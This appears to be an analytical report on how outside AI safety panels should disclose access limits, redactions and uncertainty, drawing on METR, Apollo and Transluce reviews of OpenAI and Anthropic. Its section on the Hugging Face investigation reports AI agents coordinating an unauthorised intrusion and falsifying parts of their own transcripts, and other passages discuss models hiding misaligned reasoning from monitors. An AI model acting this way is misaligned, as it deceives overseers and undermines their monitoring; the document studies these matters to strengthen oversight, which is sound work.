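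A reader can infer from the system card that METR measured GPT-5's abilities and found them in line with the trend, and that OpenAI vouched for the conditions needed to take those results at face value. The card does not show that METR verified those conditions. To OpenAI's credit, it lists METR's key assumptions in a table beside the assertions that support them, although it gives only summarised examples.

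METR also pointed out that if it had found significant risks, the best moment to act would already have passed, because the risks apply to internal use and theft of the model. A panel should therefore also give the date of the decision it was asked to inform.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk in the autumn of 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review by its own staff, sample data from its alignment tests and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision about a model's autonomy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)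 lists all of this material separately from the public evidence.

METR again used an assurance checklist, and Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. OpenAI had given METR a similar assurance about GPT-5 two months earlier. The Anthropic case is not evidence that OpenAI's answer was wrong, but a company can evidently give a mistaken answer, apparently in good faith, and discover the mistake only because an outsider asks a follow-up question. This is a strong reason to keep evidence that a company has only attested to separate from evidence that the panel has examined.

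METR tried to test the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but readers can take that into account because METR reported the number. METR also disclosed that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into the newer model.

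METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but it only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims behind that conclusion: that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought the model might have learned to pursue misaligned goals without writing about them, especially if training had discouraged such writing. This slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion but did not overturn it, because the model's abilities were limited. Readers can trace how the corrected answer led to the disagreement and how the disagreement affected the verdict.

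Readers can't see Anthropic's checklist answers because METR was able to publish only its questions. But METR did identify which redactions in Anthropic's report mattered to its assessment. They covered the estimates of computing power and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and METR considered these redactions appropriate.

The final review also covers an improved version of the report METR first received. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime. Those fixes are good for safety, but a reader who saw only the final list would underestimate how much the reviewers had found.

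In 2026, METR showed which text it had assessed by publishing separate reviews of different versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the report on Claude Opus 4.6 as it stood on 11 February, and a second review assesses the version METR received on 3 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to publish something similar to the March version and promised to update its review if any changes materially affected its opinions. In May, METR (2026) released two reviews of another Anthropic document and recommended the original review, which covers the text as METR first received it.

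The May reviews cover only the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. METR later reviewed two sections of the company's August report and published the results separately, on 20 October and 5 November. A news story could easily say "METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report", and readers would probably think METR had assessed the whole report.

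### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigators who went to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in planned to spend two days there but spent six in total because their first evidence was incomplete (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search worked well for finding intruders but was a poor way to learn how other agents behaved. The investigators described the limits of their data in draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, many of them new, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board where the attack was organised.

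They then checked how complete the new set was by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the action behind each one in the transcripts. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, the data covered a bit over 90% of the activity itself. A panel could use this method whenever it receives records that someone else has selected.

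Most of the grades appear in the report. The investigators examined the original transcripts, and OpenAI attested that nobody had redacted them. OpenAI estimated that the main message board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the system that hosted it. The investigators wrote that this fitted their own understanding but that they had not looked into it carefully. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They also asked for the exact time of each action, but OpenAI replied that it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct the timings. OpenAI limited how many passages of raw reasoning the investigators could print, so they paraphrased others in curly brackets, which lets readers distinguish the paraphrases from the agents' own words.

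Original records can be wrong too. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only obvious, small-scale experiments, but could not rule out subtler falsification. Readers would not have learned this from a grade of "examined in original form". The panel should therefore add a note if anyone, including the system under review, could have altered the records.

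The report supports conclusions about what the agents did, and to some extent why, but almost only for the week from 7 to 13 July. It does not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. Those questions matter most to anyone deciding whether to resume training. According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged in July that an investigation that also traced the root causes could take weeks or months. OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on the investigators' work, but the investigators did not see it before publication or confirm its claims.

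### When AI agents read the evidence

Nobody could have read all the Hugging Face transcripts in six days. Many were several million tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process). A million tokens is around 750,000 words of English, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. So the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using an estimated $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could.

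Wijk and colleagues considered the agents significantly less reliable than human researchers. In their examples, one agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Small changes in the question could also have large effects on the results. An AI classifier looking for agents that wanted to tamper with their own records found them in at least 20% of the transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria found them in around 50%. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote on X that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, Mother Jones reported.

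Bias may be a bigger problem than random error. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so the investigators worried that its summaries made the agents look more honest or more impressive than they were. The model also ran about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have caught it.

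They still had good reason to use it, because otherwise they could have read only a small fraction of the transcripts by hand and would have struggled to see how hundreds of agents had coordinated. A panel in the same position should split the "examined in original form" grade to show what people read, what AI read with human checks and what only AI read. It should also name the model it used.

Ideally, the panel would also measure the AI's error rate. Panel members could read 50 randomly chosen passages before seeing the AI's analysis of them, then count how often the AI got something important wrong. If it made serious errors in 5 of the 50, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 22%. Even this wide range is much more informative than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. A second model that had no part in the incident would help with bias, though a developer may not want a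 rival's system to process its confidential records.

### The October pilot review

METR and Redwood Research had far better access in the pilot review they published on 22 October 2026, but the public learned much less from it. One researcher from each group spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from it.

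The summary gives a clear cut-off date. The reviewers assessed the monitoring system as it existed on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. The findings were three months old by the time the public heard about the review. The reviewers marked the later fixes as unverified because they had only OpenAI's word for them.

A reader can safely infer that the system had real weaknesses in July, because finding a weakness proves it exists. Outsiders cannot tell from the summary how thoroughly the reviewers searched each part of the system, whether the redactions concealed anything important or how well the monitoring works now. The public would have learned almost nothing from a favourable verdict in the same format, because its value would depend on those details. OpenAI could still learn a great deal from the private report. The reviewers said the pilot was not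 meant to provide full public transparency, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relayed CNBC's reporting.

How much evidence a panel can access therefore doesn't determine how well it informs the public. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic relied mainly on documents and staff answers, yet its readers can see what METR asked for, where it disagreed and how much each disagreement mattered. The pilot's reviewers saw the code itself but could tell the public very little. Before it starts, a panel should decide whether it is only advising the company or also informing the public, because the public can't use a list of evidence that only the company can read.

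### Do long lists of exclusions help the reader?

A sceptic could object that detailed lists of limits protect reviewers more than they inform readers. Adding another exclusion takes a reviewer almost no effort, and the reviewer can point to it if something goes wrong later. Readers are left to work out which of thirty caveats matter, and most will instead ignore the list or dismiss the whole review.

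The reaction to the Hugging Face investigation partly supports this objection. Mother Jones cited the investigators' six days on site and reliance on AI agents, and called the investigation "not exactly a complete study". That is true, but the investigators never claimed otherwise, and these limits do not affect all their findings equally. A few missing messages would hardly change the finding that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, but biased AI summaries could seriously distort the account of why they did so.

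A panel should tie each gap in its evidence to the conclusion it weakens. METR did something close to this in its 2025 review of an Anthropic report, where it graded every issue by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue created meaningful uncertainty about a claim but did not change the conclusion, and a critical one would probably have affected it. METR had a dozen complaints but found no critical issues, so readers could see why it still agreed with Anthropic.

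METR also advised Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently. Panels can apply the same test to evidence they did not see. In the imagined review, the panel could write, "The developer refused to show us which systems the model can change, so we have no view on how much damage it could do if the monitor missed something." That would be much more useful than "access permissions were out of scope," which would protect the panel but tell the reader very little. If filling a gap would not change any conclusion, the panel can move it to an appendix.

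It is harder for a panel to judge whether missing material matters when it has never seen that material. METR could judge whether Anthropic's redactions mattered because it had read the unredacted text. If the developer refuses to share material, the panel can only identify the claim that the material was supposed to support, and it shouldn't guess that the material would have been reassuring. If the main conclusion depends on that claim, the panel should either say that its advice holds only if the claim is true or decline to give the conclusion.

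## How do access and publication terms limit what a panel can say?

When a developer refuses to share something, a panel can qualify its advice or decline to give any, but it can tell readers why only if its contract allows it. The contract also determines which models and records the panel sees, whom it can interview, how long it has and what the company can remove before publication. No advisory panel in frontier AI appears to have published its contract. Several evaluators have disclosed parts of theirs, and the terms they agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 are a good guide to what a panel would have to negotiate.

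### OpenAI's pledge and the November agreements

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The November agreements gave four organisations access to specific material for specific questions. The table's entries for Transluce come from its own page, and those for the other three come from announcements quoted by Mowshowitz, ITPro and Mother Jones. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, adds some of Apollo's terms. A dash marks a point that these sources don't settle.

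| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Four claims about subversion | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Time and staff | Six people for four months | — | Six weeks from early December; about eight more intended in early 2027 | — |
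| Models and records | Code, data, training results and model checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the one run | A handful of models, at least one internal-only; selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Employees | Those OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | — | Researchers who can provide context | — |
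| Publication | Two reports, with redactions at OpenAI's request | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | One report, on released models only, with redactions at OpenAI's request | Findings as the work progresses |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had been its technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He also called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back.

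Korbak has an obvious grievance, but his account fits that of Mikita Balesni, another of the three. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, given what Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. She may be right, since a narrow question needs less access than a broad one, but that does not settle whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees with the critics on that point. It wrote that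 its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access."

### Access to models and records

Anthropic gives METR broad access with listed exceptions, whereas OpenAI lists what its assessors can see. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The contract excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models.

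This matters most for problems that nobody outside the company has thought of. Under OpenAI's terms, assessors have to know that a record exists before they can ask for it. In the earlier example of the four routes to the internet, a reviewer with access only to the files on those four would have little chance of discovering a fifth, while a reviewer who could browse the company's internal documents might come across it.

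Anthropic's exclusions still limit what METR can conclude. Any safety claim that depends on a model's architectural details relies on what Anthropic says about them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The article also reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

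OpenAI has broader grounds for refusing to share material with Apollo. It can refuse if sharing would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo will struggle to check this. Almost any internal record of a frontier model contains some intellectual property, so a company that wanted to hide a bad result could usually cite a permitted reason.

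Transluce's terms deal with this problem better. Transluce can ask for more access as its work proceeds, and OpenAI decides each request. Transluce will then report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The reporting won't itself give Transluce more access, but OpenAI will have to decide each request knowing that readers will be able to see any pattern of refusals.

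METR had asked for much more than it got. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, it wanted outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In October, it proposed an alignment assessment that would survey misalignment broadly and identify the worst outcomes a developer's AI agents could plausibly cause. To run independent experiments, assessors would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and about limits on access.

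OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR can set its own priorities and decide what to search for, but only within the chosen training run, so a clean result would describe only that run. To draw conclusions about OpenAI's models in general, METR would need evidence that this run was typical, and it may well not be, since it is the largest to date.

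### Interviews and attestations

Employees often know about problems that aren't written down. Apollo can interview only people OpenAI has authorised in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint can't raise it with Apollo in confidence. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

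A panel can miss a serious problem if the company chooses whom it may interview. Suppose 200 people worked on a training run and ten of them know of a serious problem with its monitoring. A panel that picks eight people at random has about a 34% chance of reaching at least one of the ten, and with 30 interviews the chance rises to about 81%. If the company offers a list of 20 people that leaves out all ten, the chance is zero even if the panel interviews everyone on it. This can happen without bad faith, because managers naturally put forward the people who designed a system, and those people may be the last to hear how it fails.

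Private interviews would help only if staff felt free to talk. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and their colleague could make other employees more cautious with outside assessors. This seems likely whether or not the dismissal was justified.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If an engineer mentions that the monitors were switched off for two days, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs and publish it as its own finding, or ask OpenAI to attest to the gap and report it on OpenAI's authority. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

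There is a good case for such a rule, because employees misremember things and pass on rumours, and a company is likely to check a formal statement more carefully than an engineer checks a casual remark. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over findings that appear in no log and that the panel can learn only from employees, such as pressure to approve a model quickly. OpenAI would have little reason to attest to such pressure, and asking for an attestation could reveal which employee had talked. A panel that accepts this rule should at least be free to describe the subject of each attestation it didn't get, because "OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about monitoring coverage" is much more useful than "OpenAI declined one attestation".

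### Time and the choice of reviewers

If all six of Apollo's people work full-time for four months, they will put in 24 person-months, about six times what the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case put in. Transluce has only six weeks. If it asked for an important dataset after two weeks and OpenAI took another two to agree, Transluce would have two weeks left to analyse it. Its log would be more informative if it dated each request and reply, since a late approval can have nearly the same effect as a refusal.

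A panel with broad access can run short of time to use it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that METR's six people at Anthropic would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the volume of internal material. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of practice behind them. His firm sells security services, so he has some interest in saying that more people are needed, but the METR team's small size supports his point. The team can support firm conclusions about the areas it chooses to study but can say little about the rest.

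OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check people who will see its secrets, but it could also use vague security concerns to keep out a well-known critic. A panel can guard against this by publishing how many of its proposed members the company rejected and on which of the agreed grounds.

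Anthropic protects its secrets partly by isolating the embedded team. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work. This makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents the team's colleagues from checking its reasoning before publication. A small panel under the same rule should ask for at least one cleared reviewer who took no part in the work.

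### Redaction and advance sight

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The final terms vary widely, even within one company. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the second and third can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

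A company's right to approve publication can skew the overall picture even if every published review is honest. If six of ten reviews are favourable and the company approves all six but only one of the four critical ones, 86% of the published reviews are favourable, compared with 60% of all reviews. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has blocked a review, and SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous report. But when an evaluator needs permission to publish, readers can't infer anything from the absence of a review.

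METR's right to publish is much stronger. Anthropic wrote that it cannot veto publication but can require redactions in "narrow, predefined categories", as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports in Spanish. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR used another method that a panel could copy. It wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report and kept control of its conclusions.

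Even when a panel has strong access and publication rights, readers must take some of its reasoning on trust, as METR's November report on Anthropic illustrates. After what it called a "deep-access investigation" lasting months, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* noted that Anthropic had redacted the bottleneck analysis. METR said the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. To its credit, Anthropic did not suppress the alarming conclusion, but outsiders can't check one of the main reasons for it.

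Apollo and Transluce, which both assess OpenAI, have to accept its requests to redact confidential material, including evidence behind their conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and both assessors can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. That is an improvement on the pilot review in July and August, when METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose the redactions.

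Transluce has also agreed not to publish results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. This restriction may matter more than any redaction, because decisions about training and internal use concern these models. Transluce might find that OpenAI's evaluations catch deception in a released model but miss it in a newer internal one, and its public report could then describe only the first result. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees such decisions, will receive the full, unredacted findings.

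A panel that examines internal models but cannot discuss the results should say so in every report, in the same words. If it mentioned the restriction only after finding something bad, the mention would reveal the finding, and readers would take its absence to mean that the panel had found nothing bad.

OpenAI also gets to see Transluce's report before release. Seeing a report early lets a company correct factual errors and repair a vulnerability before attackers read about it. The company can also change the system under review, so that the published report describes a version that no longer exists. The panel can address this by stating when the company received the draft, how the panel changed the text in response, and which repairs the panel has not verified. None of this helps if the company decides before it receives the panel's advice, so the contract should tie the delivery date to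 the decision, not to publication.

### Who settles a dispute?

Transluce first takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and raise concerns with the committee directly if that is not enough. The committee is a sensible place to appeal because it oversees the executives, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation can order the company to hand over a document.

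The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, obtain access to them through technical interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules would specify that this access includes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a provider gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, welcomed the draft partly because clearer powers would reduce the risk of long legal battles. A panel working under contract has no such powers. If it can't negotiate the access it needs, it can complain publicly, where its terms allow, or leave.

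An evaluator that walks away from an AI company risks losing the chance to work with it again. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies in the absence of uniform rules. OpenAI's agreements contain a mild version of this imbalance. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, and METR's second assessment still depends on agreement about its scope, so both have something to lose if they annoy OpenAI now. This does not mean either will soften its findings, but a panel would be in a stronger position if its contract fixed the terms of the next review before it delivered the first.

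### AEF-1 and OpenAI's principles

OpenAI's statement that no standards exist is only partly right, because the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. But AEF-1 covers third-party evaluations in general, and no developer has to follow it. Evaluators are also largely writing their own rules, since Transluce founded and chairs the Forum.

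Its best-known critic, Bak-Coleman (2026), focuses on the clauses about independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he acknowledges that AEF-1 checks evaluators' employment and requires them to disclose ownership by a competitor, but he finds gaps in both clauses and in the treatment of personal ties and donors. He also argues that evaluators may worry they will not be invited back if they write a critical report, and that AEF-1 cannot address this. A checklist completed for one evaluation can hardly capture that pressure, because it concerns access to future evaluations.

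In September 2026, the Forum published an open letter with conditions specifically for embedded work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) drew more than 100 signatures at first. Its conditions include the following, which OpenAI's agreements meet to varying degrees:

- **Independence and editorial control.** Developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it or make any payment depend on its findings. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. It has editorial control, apart from redactions and the ban on results about internal models.
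- **Different viewpoints.** Developers should embed several organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of company staff. OpenAI chose four organisations, but gave each its own subject, so they will have few chances to disagree about the same evidence.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and developers should actively help them. Transluce and Apollo published fairly detailed terms. Goodfire's are much vaguer.

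*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document by Ahmad that OpenAI published on 22 September, with four areas for assessment and seven principles for how assessors should work. The principles give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish, and they let developers request redactions. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and the claim should name the risks and conditions it covers as well as its assumptions and limits. This definition would be a good template for the question a developer puts to a panel.

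The first area is the safety case, at every stage from training to external deployment. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence is sound and whether its teams had followed the safety case's conditions. The second area is safeguards. Assessors would test these with partial knowledge of how they work, for example to see whether users can get around them.

The November agreements cover only part of this programme. They deal with training and internal use, and Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI had asked for a very similar check eight weeks earlier. Until someone carries it out, a panel advising OpenAI would have to assume that staff apply the safeguards as written, and it should state that assumption.

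### Which limits can disclosure repair?

Disclosure works well for terms that might have biased the panel but did not keep evidence from it. Readers who know that the company approved the reviewers, paid for their computing and saw the draft three weeks early can decide how much to discount the opinion, and they can still judge the panel's reasons for themselves.

When a company redacts evidence that a panel has examined, the panel's conclusion still has support, but only the panel and the company can see it. The panel can help by saying what type of evidence is missing, which conclusion depends on it and whether the panel agrees with the redaction. Readers still can't check the conclusion against the missing evidence, so they can rely on it only if they trust the panel's judgement. This is the case with METR's finding about bottlenecks at Anthropic.

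If the company chose the records or the interviewees, the panel has to disclose this and narrow its conclusion to match. Interviews with eight employees chosen by OpenAI could support the statement "None of the eight employees OpenAI selected knew of a monitoring failure," but not "OpenAI's staff know of no monitoring failure," even with a footnote explaining how OpenAI selected the eight. The panel also has to limit its conclusion to the periods and models it could examine. Apollo will assess whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, but its access covers only agreed periods, so it can't rule out attempts at other times.

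If a safety claim depends on a refused document, an unavailable model or a conversation that never took place, the panel has no basis for endorsing it, even if the panel discloses why the evidence is missing. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves the public in the same position, because outsiders cannot learn how those models behave from an explanation of the ban. Limited access weakens critical findings much less, since a flaw found in one permitted system is real even if every other system was off limits.

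The most damaging term is one that stops a panel from describing its other restrictions, because readers then can't tell a well-supported conclusion from an unsupported one. Before a panel negotiates access to individual datasets, it should insist on the right to list the requests the company refused and describe the kind of material that was redacted. Agreeing to this doesn't require the company to reveal trade secrets, and Anthropic has already granted METR much of this right. The panel should also keep the right to give no opinion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

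## How should a panel report uncertainty and disagreement?

A panel with enough evidence to give an opinion will still rarely be certain of it, and its members will rarely agree on everything. If the panel writes only that "serious harm is unlikely", readers have to guess how unlikely, how good the evidence is and whether all the members think so.

In the imagined review of whether a developer's staff can safely use a new model to write code, the panel may be unsure how likely a serious incident is. It may also doubt the evidence behind its estimate, perhaps because the monitoring system was tested only on familiar kinds of sabotage. And it may know that it lacks something important, such as the list of systems the model can change, which the developer refused to supply. The developer can make harm less likely by adding a safeguard, and almost anyone with access can run better tests, but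 only the developer can supply the list. If the panel reports only "low confidence", the developer can't tell whether the panel wants a safeguard, better tests or the list.

People often confuse the likelihood of harm with the quality of the evidence. An engineer who has checked 10,000 sessions and found 100 failures can put the failure rate at 1%, give or take about 0.2 percentage points. A colleague who has checked none might also guess 1%. If they then check 50 new sessions together and find two failures, the engineer should hardly change her estimate, while her colleague should probably raise his a lot.

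### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses one scale for confidence in a finding and another for the likelihood of an outcome in its guidance to authors (Mastrandrea et al., 2010).

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. To choose one, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence. The guidance warns against reading these levels as probabilities.

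The likelihood scale does express probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

An AI panel could borrow the idea, but it would have to change the scales. The lowest likelihood category is too wide for severe harms, since it covers both a 1% risk and a one-in-a-million risk. If a developer made 20 separate decisions that each carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. At one in a million, it would be about 0.002%.

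The confidence scale also combines evidence and agreement in one word. "Medium confidence" could mean that the evidence is good but the experts disagree about it, or that they agree based on very little evidence. A panel should report the two ratings separately.

An AI panel needs a special category for withheld evidence, which the IPCC doesn't have because it works mainly from published research. In the imagined review, the panel might write that a serious incident is unlikely (5 to 15%), that the tests behind this estimate are weak, and that it can't estimate the damage without the list of systems.

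### What readers make of the words

In a 2009 experiment, Budescu, Broomell and Por tested how well people understand the IPCC's terms. They gave 223 people sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked for a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the probability the authors had meant. Some participants saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range printed beside the term in each sentence.

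The participants tended to read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable. Access to the table did little to correct this, but printing the ranges in the sentence helped. In 2012, the same researchers repeated the comparison with 556 people from across the United States. People's views on climate change influenced how they read the words, but the printed ranges helped whatever those views were. A 2014 study by Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages.

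In a reanalysis of the 2009 data, Smithson and colleagues found that readers distorted "very unlikely" more than "very likely" and disagreed more about its meaning, even when they had the numbers. This finding is even more relevant to safety advice because panels that write about catastrophes will mostly need the unlikely end of the scale.

These were ordinary people reading sentences about the climate, and a developer's safety staff might do better. Still, a panel loses little by putting the range in the sentence itself, as in "unlikely (5 to 15%)", and a glossary at the back of the report is a poor substitute.

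Panels may be able to admit uncertainty without losing much of their readers' trust if they give numerical ranges. In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty about facts such as unemployment figures affects trust, in five experiments with 5,780 participants. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more. The experiments did not cover disagreement among experts, which may affect trust differently.

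False precision is a more serious worry, which is why the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case published no probabilities. A panel can guard against it by giving a wide range and explaining how it was reached. If the members can't defend any range, they should give none and say why.

### A panel of nine

Suppose nine members each estimate the chance that a model will cause a serious incident within six months. Their answers are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 40%.

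The median is 3% and the mean is about 9%. If the developer has said it will accept a risk of up to 5%, it would go ahead based on the median but stop based on the mean. One member's estimate accounts for nearly half of the mean, which would fall to 5.5% without it. The panel could also average the logarithms of the odds, a common way to combine forecasts, which gives about 4.6%. All three methods are defensible, but none shows that six members put the risk at 5% or less while three put it at 10% or more.

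The panel should therefore publish all nine estimates, without names if necessary, and then find out why they differ. Members may have understood "serious incident" differently, in which case they should agree on a definition and estimate again. Some may have read evidence that others skipped, or members may disagree about one claim.

Imagine that the claim concerns the monitoring system. All nine members agree that the risk would be 1% if the monitor catches agents that hide their actions, and 41% if it doesn't. If *q* is a member's probability that the monitor fails, that member's estimate of the overall risk is:

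(1 − *q*) × 1% + *q* × 41% = 1% + *q* × 40%

The member who said 3% must think there is a 5% chance that the monitor fails. For the member who said 10% it is 22.5%, and for the one who said 40% it is 97.5%. They disagree about the model because they disagree about how likely the monitor is to fail, which someone can test.

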